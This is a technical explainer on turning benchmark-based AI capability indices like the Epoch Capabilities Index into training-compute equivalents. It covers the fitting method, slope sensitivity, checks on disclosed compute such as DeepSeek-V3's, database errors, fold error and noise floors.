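# Testing index-derived compute equivalents against disclosed training runs and ablations

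## How a capability index is turned into a compute equivalent

A compute equivalent expresses an AI model's capability as the amount of computation that developers would have needed to match the model if they had used one known training method and changed only the scale. Researchers combine the model's scores on many tests into one number, a capability index, and then convert that number into computation using other models whose training details are public. Compute equivalents are useful because an index point means nothing by itself and computation has a price, and because the developers of models such as GPT-4 have not published how much computation they used.

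### Training compute and benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. For most language models a rule of thumb comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule for estimating training compute, usually called 6ND, multiplies six by the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens (D), which are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six counts operations per parameter per token: about two for the model to make a prediction and about four more for the training procedure to calculate how to correct it. Meta trained Llama-2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, on two trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan,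 Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same figure.

A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its recipe, meaning the architecture, data and training procedure. Developers often use one recipe to train a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes. The Llama-2 family, for example, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Capability rises fairly regularly with compute within a family, but much less regularly across families, because some recipes produce far more capability than others from the same compute.

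Researchers compare capability using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark like this is useful for one to three years before it saturates, meaning that scores bunch up near the maximum. Models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard benchmark or close to 100% on an easy one, so scores reflect differences in ability only in the middle range. For example, GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

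A capability index is meant to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. The simplest kind is an average, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which covers a fixed set of benchmarks. Its publisher releases new versions as the old tests stop being useful. An average only works for models tested on all the same benchmarks, so it is hard to use for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

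### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), takes a different route. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics, which they borrowed in spirit from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D (no relation to the D in 6ND) and a slope α. The expected score is then

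score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Well above that point the curve flattens towards 100%, and well below it towards 0%, which is how the formula represents saturation.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as a model's capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the published index's scale, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly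 equal ability better, but over a narrower range.

C, D and α cannot be observed directly, so they have to be estimated from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which left about four fifths of the possible pairings blank. The fit is still possible because different models share some benchmarks. If one model was tested on an easy and a middling benchmark, and another on the middling one and a hard one, the shared benchmark puts both models and all three benchmarks on a common scale. To keep enough overlap, the researchers dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their least-squares procedure, which runs in seconds, starts with all capabilities and difficulties at zero and all slopes at one. It then adjusts them together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, while mildly penalizing large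 values.

The fitting procedure uses no information about training compute or release dates at this stage, so if capability later turns out to rise with compute, the procedure did not create that relation.

The resulting scale has an arbitrary origin and unit. Adding the same constant to every C and every D does not change the predicted scores, because C and D enter the model only as a difference. Multiplying every C and D by some factor and dividing every slope by the same factor also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Other latent scores have the same property. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a similar fitted capability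 score, notes that the score's origin and unit are arbitrary.

The published ECI stretches and shifts this scale so that GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI has kept the logistic formula but replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one to get better-justified error ranges, according to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*.

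### From index points to compute

The conversion rests on one more equation, again from Ho and colleagues:

C = k log F + b

F is a model's training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the number of capability units a model gains when its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The efficiency term b is the part of the score that compute does not account for at that k. A better training recipe has a higher b, so it reaches the same capability with fewer operations.

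Ho and colleagues first estimated k. They looked for model families in which every model had the same algorithms and data, plotted capability against log compute within each family, and took the slope of the best-fit line. They had enough data for three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, and the slopes for individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. At the average slope, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability, and a tenfold increase adds about 0.39.

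The estimate excludes all the other models with known compute because pooling them would bias it. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so with a single line fitted to all the models, the effect of better recipes would be counted as an effect of compute. The researchers tried this and got k = 0.22. They also left distilled models out of the main analysis. These are trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, so the compute of their final training run doesn't account for everything that produced their capability.

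With k in hand, b follows for any model whose compute is known, by subtraction: b = C − k log F. The more common use goes the other way. Take two models and suppose they had the same b. Then the whole gap between their scores has to come from compute, and the ratio of compute is

exp(gap / k)

GPT-4 and GPT-5 make a convenient example. Their scores of 1.60 and 2.65 leave a gap of 1.05. Dividing by 0.168 gives 6.25, and exp(6.25) is about 520. On this reckoning, developers who kept GPT-4's recipe would have needed about 520 times GPT-4's training compute to reach GPT-5's score. With LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 the factor drops to about 190. With LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 it is about 6,300. (The arithmetic is ours. Ho and colleagues give the scores and the slopes, and do not multiply them out for this pair.)

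So a change in k that looks modest moves the answer by a factor of 33, because k divides the capability gap inside an exponential. The effect grows with the size of the gap. For two models only 0.2 units apart, the same two extreme slopes give factors of 2.7 and 5.3, which are close enough for many purposes. Compute equivalents are therefore far more reliable between models with similar scores than across generations. Errors in the scores pass through the same exponential, so at k = 0.168, misjudging a model's capability by 0.1 units changes its compute equivalent by a factor of 1.8.

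The arbitrary scale, however, does not affect the compute equivalent. Adding a constant to every capability score leaves the gap unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies the gap and k by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But a k estimated on one scale cannot be used on another, and the value 0.168 belongs to the scale on which GPT-5 scores 2.65. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart on the published ECI, which allows a rough conversion. The paper lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 and 1.97, so 20 ECI points correspond to roughly 0.7 to 0.85 of the paper's units, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth about ten ECI points. This conversion ignores later changes to the fitting method and some doubt about which setting of GPT-5 is the anchor, but it is good enough to show what the error ranges imply. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's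 o1-mini a score of 136.6 with a 90% range from 133.0 to 138.0, and that five-point range covers a factor of about three in compute.

Converting the capability gap between two models into a compute ratio requires only k. Stating a compute equivalent in FLOP also requires choosing a reference family, whose efficiency term is b_ref. The compute equivalent is then exp((C − b_ref)/k), the compute at which the reference recipe would reach capability C.

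### Llama-2 FLOP as a unit

The idea of restating capability in one model family's FLOP is older than the ECI. Ruan and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name "f-equivalent FLOPs", meaning the FLOP a model in reference family f would need to match another model. They chose Llama-2 as f because it was then the most widely used open family, and plotted their results effectively in units of Llama-2 compute.

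"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" starts with the results of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on about eight standard benchmarks. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first combination, which is close to a general average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The paper uses these components as the model's capability, S, which is therefore a short list of numbers rather than a single number like the ECI.

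To convert S into compute they first need a scalar. They pick some target task, find the weights on S that best predict performance on it, and call the weighted sum P. Within the reference family they fit a straight line,

P = w log F + b

and then solve it for F, using the P of whatever model they want to convert:

log(f-equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

Apart from the letters, this is the ECI conversion, with w in the role of k. The differences lie in what goes into it.

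P is a weighted sum of benchmark results, so anyone who knows the weights can compute it directly. The ECI's C is a latent quantity that nobody can calculate from one model's scores alone, because it depends on the benchmark difficulties and slopes estimated in the joint fit. It can also shift a little when other models are added to the data. However, the latent approach can handle missing scores, while principal component analysis needs a nearly full table. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs, which would not work for a table that is four fifths empty. The latent approach also passes each benchmark's scores through a separate S-curve before comparing models. The principal components are linear in the raw scores, so a benchmark on which most models score near the ceiling contributes little and distorts the result somewhat.

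The weights in P also depend on the target task, so a model that is strong at programming may have a large Llama-2 compute equivalent for predicting its performance as an agent and a smaller one for predicting its commonsense reasoning. The ECI assigns the model one capability, and hence one compute equivalent for a given reference. The task-specific version seems clearly better for forecasting a particular skill, but people asking how much a whole recipe has improved want a single figure, which the ECI version provides.

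### Actual compute, effective compute and yearly rates

Several neighbouring quantities also come in FLOP or in multiples of FLOP, and people mix them up.

The compute that developers actually use can move in the opposite direction to the compute equivalent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put its effort into the later stages of training. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the paper's scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At k = 0.168, that gap makes GPT-5 worth about 28 times the compute of GPT-4.5. The difference between this ratio and the ratio of actual compute is due to the improvement in recipe.

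Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the recipe relative to some baseline. If a recipe needs a third of the compute that the baseline needs for the same result, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24. In the notation above, effective compute is F × exp((b − b_ref)/k). Substituting C = k log F + b shows that this is mathematically identical to the compute equivalent. In practice, people calculate effective compute by multiplying known FLOP by gains measured in training experiments, but they infer a compute equivalent from benchmark scores. The two figures can therefore disagree, and a disagreement is informative when both the compute and the recipe are public.

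Effective compute also depends on how "the same result" is measured. Many experiments use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text during the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI recently published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Converting those scores into compute would put o3 ahead by a factor of a hundred or more, while converting the losses would put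 the two models about level. For this reason, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives separate guesses for how much better algorithms increase effective compute each year, about 4.5-fold on practical tasks and somewhat less than threefold on loss alone.

Those last figures are yearly rates, whereas a compute equivalent belongs to one model or a pair of models. A yearly rate of efficiency gain describes how fast b rises across many models over time, about sixfold a year in the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Dividing the gain between two models by the time between their releases is a poor way to estimate that rate. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If treated as a trend, a fivefold reduction in compute in one month compounds to a factor of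 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Comparing the two models' compute is still sensible, but the difference comes from the two companies' different recipes and has little to do with the release dates.

### Three premises

Every conversion of a capability index into a compute equivalent depends on three premises: a single number describes a model's capability, that number rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope of the line, k, is the same for every training recipe.

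A single number cannot fully describe a model's capability, and Epoch AI calls the assumption that it can "over-simplified" in its own account of the method. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the ECI model accounts for about 81% of the variation in results on average, and for those with more than 25 scores, 71%. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI systems. If a model's strengths happen to match the benchmarks it has taken, its C will be too high, and the exponential used to calculate its compute equivalent turns a slight excess into a large one. Comparing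 models with similar profiles of strengths reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The straight line has better support, though the evidence is limited. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, a straight line between log compute and their main capability component explained over 90% of the variation. But most families contain only three to five models, and almost any steadily rising curve looks straight through so few points. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes that any present measure deserves this reading. It argues that the nearly straight rise of the ECI and the exponential rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete are the same trend with a transformed axis, and that there is no fact about which axis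 is right.

The objection is a good one, but the conversion doesn't need a true measure of capability. An index that is linear in log compute within the reference family is enough, whatever it measures. Analysts can check this over the range the family covers, but beyond that range they have to choose the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve does, so the scores alone do not determine the spacing of the scale.

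A formula in *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a training method, shows how much can hang on this. It relates compute to an average benchmark score S by

compute = K(1 − S)^(−1/α)

where K is a constant for each recipe and α, unrelated to the slope in the ECI, sets how fast the cost of further progress grows. Here log compute rises with −log(1 − S). In the ECI approach, applied to a single benchmark, it rises with log(S/(1 − S)). Close to a perfect score the two expressions are nearly the same. Low down they part ways: going from 20% to 40% moves the ECI expression by 0.98 and the other by only 0.29, so if the two agree near the top, the ECI formula implies a much larger increase in compute for the early gains.

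The two formulas share the remaining premise, that a better recipe divides the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. This follows because recipes differ only in K in *InfiX-V1* and only in b in the ECI conversion. The premise fails if recipes also differ in k. If the reference recipe has slope k₁ and the new one has slope k₂, setting their capabilities equal gives a compute equivalent proportional to F^(k₂/k₁), where F is the actual compute. With a shared slope, the compute equivalent would be a fixed multiple of F. With k₁ = 0.168 and k₂ = 0.20, each tenfold increase in actual compute raises the compute equivalent about 15-fold, so the new recipe's advantage grows with scale. An experiment on small models would then underestimate the recipe's advantage in large ones.

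Expressing the answer in terms of one named family, as Ruan and colleagues do, reduces the problem, because "how much Llama-2 compute would match this model" has a definite answer even if other recipes have different slopes. However, that answer cannot be applied to another reference family, or assumed to give the new recipe's multiplier at another size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains may well be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they lacked the data to test this.

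## What counts as known compute, and what counts as a match

To test a compute equivalent, researchers need a known case, meaning a model or experiment whose developers have disclosed enough about the training compute and recipe to check a prediction. The disclosed figure needs as much scrutiny as the predicted one. A prediction can miss because the conversion is bad, the compute figure is wrong, or the model's index score is too uncertain.

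### Grades of disclosure

For a model's compute to count as known, its developer must disclose at least the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, because the 6ND rule then gives the compute. Many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish both. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, from which Epoch AI calculates 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3 also belong in this group, and Epoch AI labels its compute figures for all three "Confident". It lists 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model, with the weaker label "Likely". Open weights alone are not enough, since anyone can count the parameters of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, both from 2026, but Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for either. A blank may only mean that nobody has entered the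 number yet, so the developer's own report is worth checking.

Some developers go further and publish the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the usual example. Outsiders can then count the tokens and search the data for benchmark questions. They can also score the checkpoints to measure capability at many levels of compute from one training run. Checkpoints tend to understate what a shorter, complete run could do, though, because developers usually make the training steps smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the model, and a checkpoint from the middle lacks that improvement.

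The best-measured cases are controlled experiments, in which researchers train two or more models that differ in one component and compare the results. If the runs cover enough different amounts of compute, researchers can measure that component's compute multiplier directly, without separating its effect from those of other changes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the main model and several such ablations, which cover multi-token prediction (training the model to predict more than one upcoming token), different ways of balancing work inside the model, and 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic.

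The models in controlled experiments are often too small to have an index score. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on a common scale. Small experimental models often do little better than guessing on the benchmarks that matter today. So the models with the best compute measurements tend to have the weakest capability measurements, while large released models have better capability measurements but less reliable compute figures.

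Known cases are also an unusual sample because nearly all of them have open weights. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so an error measured on open models may not apply to closed ones.

Most closed models have only outside estimates of their training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on an estimate for the earlier Grok 3 and the assumption that xAI used the same amount of pretraining for both. Epoch then had to guess how much compute reinforcement learning added. A launch slide implied that it took as much as pretraining, so Epoch used that as the upper limit and a tenth of it as the lower limit, and took the geometric mean of the two results. Epoch labels both models' figures "Speculative". If a compute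 equivalent differed from either figure by a factor of three, nobody could tell which number was wrong, so neither model can serve as a test.

Some outside estimates would make the test circular. Epoch AI estimates in its notes that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3 Opus used 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP, working backwards from benchmark scores. An index built from benchmark scores would probably agree with those figures quite well, but this would be very weak evidence that its compute equivalents are accurate.

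### Checking DeepSeek-V3 two ways

A developer's disclosure sometimes includes both the size of the model and the time its chips spent on training, and the two can be checked against each other. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

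6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report also gives a total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by that time gives 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion, so the chips ran at about a third of their peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. A figure above 100% would have been impossible, and one of 2% or 3% would have suggested that the token count was too low or that the hours covered much more than this run.

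The match improves when the hours and tokens cover the same stage of training. Of the 2.788 million hours, 119,000 went into extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to be a useful assistant. The 14.8 trillion tokens were processed in the other 2.664 million hours, so the calculated speed rises to 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher speed of 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9% of peak, from DeepSeek's own measurements.

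The remaining gap comes from the 6ND rule. With 37 billion parameters in use, the rule gives 222 billion operations per token, but Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. The rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, because that work depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Multiplying 343 by 250/222 gives 386, almost exactly the speed they report.

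DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule and 3.7 × 10^24 with attention included. Some engineers also count the half of the attention calculation that covers later tokens, which the model never uses, and get about 4.2 × 10^24. These differences do not always cancel when analysts compare two models. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1-405B, which is less than 1% above the rule, but 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is 9% below it. The Qwen figure is hard to explain, since attention can only add operations. Still, all these discrepancies are small compared with the errors that come from the index.

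Another check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent, but it probably doesn't confirm them independently. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.667 million chip-hours, within about 0.1% of the disclosed 2.664 million. But the disclosed total is also exactly 14.8 times 180,000, the rounded number of chip-hours per trillion tokens in the technical report, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from the speed. DeepSeek acknowledges in the technical report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out any compute used on other models whose outputs went into the training.

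When the parameters and tokens already determine the compute, the choice of peak speed changes the utilization percentage but not the FLOP. Epoch AI calculates 22% utilization for the same run because it uses a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second, which is for 8-bit arithmetic on a different version of the chip.

When a developer discloses only the hours, however, the estimate depends directly on the utilization the analyst assumes. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI assumed 30% of a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and added 10% for post-training. But the model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters per token. By the 6ND rule, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train it on nearly 150 trillion tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A much lower utilization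 seems more likely, even though the estimate is labeled "Confident".

### Why only active parameters count

DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and many other recent models are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, the parameters are divided into many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to eight experts selected by the router and one that processes every token. The other experts do no calculations for that token and are not updated based on it. Different tokens train different experts, so all 671 billion parameters get some training over the whole run, but the number of operations per token depends on the 37 billion parameters used for that token.

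Using the total parameter count by mistake would multiply the compute by 18, to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip-hours rule out that figure, because each H800 would have needed to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak.

The inactive parameters still affect capability, because they let the model store more. They are part of the recipe, so their benefit appears in the efficiency term b. Meta's Llama 4 models are a possible example. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Epoch AI gives Scout nearly twice the training compute, 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP against 2.2 × 10^24, but a slightly lower ECI score, 130.6 against 133.1. The scores are too close for this one pair to be strong evidence, and the recipes differ in other ways.

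### Errors in compute databases

Most analysts take their compute figures from a database, usually Epoch AI's, rather than working through every technical report, and databases contain mistakes. For example, Epoch AI's note on DeepSeek-V3 uses 2.688 million GPU hours in one step, which matches neither the pretraining hours nor the total, though the error changes the utilization by less than 1%. Other discrepancies come from different choices about what to include. One Epoch AI table lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another lists it at 3.5 × 10^24.

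Errors in the entries for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B were more serious. They made it look as if capable models had been trained with very little compute, and helped push an early estimate of the yearly fall in compute requirements to about 200-fold. After corrections to the compute data, the same method gave about 60-fold.

A couple of bad entries had so much influence because the method selects the model with the lowest training compute so far at each capability level. This makes it especially likely to select models whose compute has been underestimated. It usually excludes models whose compute has been overestimated, unless they were the first to reach the level.

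Even errors with no overall bias can create a false efficiency gain. Suppose that ten models all took the same amount of compute, and that the database figures are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the ten figures will typically be about a third of the true one. With fifty models, it will be about a fifth. If the database grew from ten such models to fifty, its lowest figure would therefore typically fall by a factor of about 1.6, and efficiency would appear to improve by that much even though nothing had changed.

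In a fair test, researchers avoid this by choosing known cases for the quality of their disclosure, before anyone looks at how efficient those cases seem. Recalculating the compute for the cases that most influence the result also helps.

### Fold error

Fold error measures how far a prediction is from the disclosed or measured value. It is the larger of the two divided by the smaller, so it is never below 1:

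fold error = max(predicted/measured, measured/predicted)

For DeepSeek-V3, predictions of 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP both have a fold error of about 3. In percentage terms, the first is about 200% too high but the second is only 67% too low, and no underestimate can be more than 100% too low.

Fold error does not show whether a prediction was too high or too low, so it is best to report the direction as well. The median or geometric mean summarizes several cases better than an ordinary average, which a single thousandfold miss would dominate.

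The same formula applies to compute multipliers, but there it can make a wrong prediction look accurate. Suppose an index suggests that a new method needs 1.5 times less compute, and an experiment finds that the method makes no difference. The fold error is only 1.5, even though the prediction was wrong about whether the method saves compute. When multipliers are close to 1, the predicted and measured values are more informative than the fold error.

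### The noise floor

Even a perfect conversion would produce some fold error, because the index scores are uncertain. The noise floor is the fold error that would result if everything else were right and the model's true score lay at the far end of its published confidence interval.

To calculate it, the slope k has to be on the same scale as the published scores. Epoch AI's table gives exactly 130 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that version is the anchor, and 20 ECI points correspond to 0.84 of the units that Ho and colleagues use. Their average slope then becomes

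k = 0.168 × 20 / 0.84 = 4.0 ECI points

for each factor of e in compute, or 9.2 points for each factor of ten.

DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI score of 133.13, with an interval from 130.21 to 137.90. The upper end is 4.77 points above the score, which gives a factor of exp(4.77/4.0), or 3.3. The lower end is 2.92 points below it, which gives a factor of 2.1. Fold error ignores direction, so the floor is the larger factor, 3.3. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using the compute figures, scores and intervals that Epoch AI published in 2026.

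| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score (interval) | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 119.5 (116.3–122.4) | 2.2 |
| Llama 2-70B | 8.1 × 10^23 | 113.1 (109.1–116.8) | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115.5 (104.6–121.0) | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 (130.2–137.9) | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) | 3.1 |

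The error floor is typically a factor of about three, but it can be far higher, as it is for Llama 3.1-8B. Even a perfect conversion could miss that model's known compute by a factor of ten.

The floor also depends on the slope and on which release of the index supplied the interval. For DeepSeek-V3, the floor falls to 2.7 with LLaMA 2's slope and rises to 5.3 with LLaMA 3.1's. In an Epoch AI analysis of models up to December 2025, the interval for Llama 3.1-405B ran from 114.7 to 131.0 around a score of 127.7, which implies a floor of 26. The model has not changed since then, so anyone who reports a fold error should also state which version of the scores they used.

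These floors are also approximate because a compute equivalent compares a model with a reference family whose own scores are uncertain. If the reference point were as uncertain as DeepSeek-V3's score and the two errors were independent, the floor would rise from 3.3 to about 5.4. However, some of the uncertainty is probably common to all the models, and errors that move every model together largely cancel in a comparison. The table gives GPT-5 an interval of 146.4 to 157.6, although GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. Epoch AI's current method gives the two anchor models no uncertainty, so the table seems to come from an older method, in which part of each interval may reflect uncertainty about the whole scale.

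In any single case, a miss below the noise floor is no evidence against the index and only weak evidence for it. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick have the same ECI score, 133.13, so the conversion assigns them the same compute equivalent. Their actual compute figures, 3.3 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, differ by a factor of 1.5, which is below the floor of 3.3, but the same scores would have been about as compatible with a threefold difference.

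Several small misses in the same direction can count against the conversion. Independent noise should scatter predictions on both sides of the measured values. If ten predictions in a row were double the measured values, each miss would be below the floor, but noise would be a poor explanation for all ten.

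## Predicting compute within one model family

Two models from the same family should be the easiest case for a compute equivalent. If a developer trained both with the same recipe, they share an efficiency term, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. If the developer also disclosed the compute for both, the test is whether the difference in scores converts to the true ratio of their training compute. For example, if the larger model used ten times the compute of the smaller one, the conversion should give a factor of ten.

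Some errors in the compute figures also cancel out. Alibaba made its Qwen2.5-Coder models by training its general Qwen2.5 models further, and Epoch AI's compute figures for them appear to cover only the further training. That understates the compute for every size by about the same factor, so the ratio between two sizes is still about right.

### Straight lines with different slopes

Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that their main capability component rises linearly with log compute within each model family. Each line explained more than 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9).

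Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that this component is mostly a proxy for model size and that the method doesn't account for measurement error. A proxy for size would be enough for a test within one family, since size is what differs between the models. The objection about size matters more for comparisons between families, where a good measure has to detect the effect of a better training recipe at the same size.

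A high R² also does not show whether one family's slope fits another. Two families could each have an R² of 1 while one gained twice as much capability as the other from the same increase in compute. Ruan and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each family its own slope and starting level. They warn that predictions from a single family's line hold only for that family's scaling strategy.

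The size of the resulting error follows from the conversion formula. Within a family, the index gap is k_family × log(true ratio). An analyst who doesn't know the family's slope has to use a reference slope, k_ref, and gets

predicted ratio = exp(index gap / k_ref) = (true ratio)^(k_family / k_ref)

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent is 1 and the prediction is exact. The prediction is too high if the family's slope is steeper than the reference slope, and too low if it is shallower. The fold error grows with the range of compute because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent. If the family's slope is 20% steeper than the reference, the predicted factor is about 4,000 when the true factor is 1,000.

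Ho and colleagues found slopes of 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Including distilled models let them add Qwen2.5, at 0.15, which lowered the average from 0.168 to 0.1625. Pooling all models gave a slope of 0.22, which is steeper than any single family's.

### Leaving one family out

We can use these slopes for a simple test by treating the compute of one of the three Meta families as unknown and estimating it from the family's index gap, using the average slope of the other two. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest model in each family. We calculated them from the fitted slopes, and Ho and colleagues do not run such a test.

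| Family and sizes | Own slope | Average of the other two | True compute ratio | Predicted ratio | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 14 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 9.6 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 53 | 12 | 4.3 |

Llama 3.1 has the largest error partly because its model sizes are so far apart. Over a tenfold range of compute, the same slopes would give fold errors of 1.3 for LLaMA, 2.2 for Llama 2 and 2.3 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's error would then be close to Llama 2's, but in the opposite direction.

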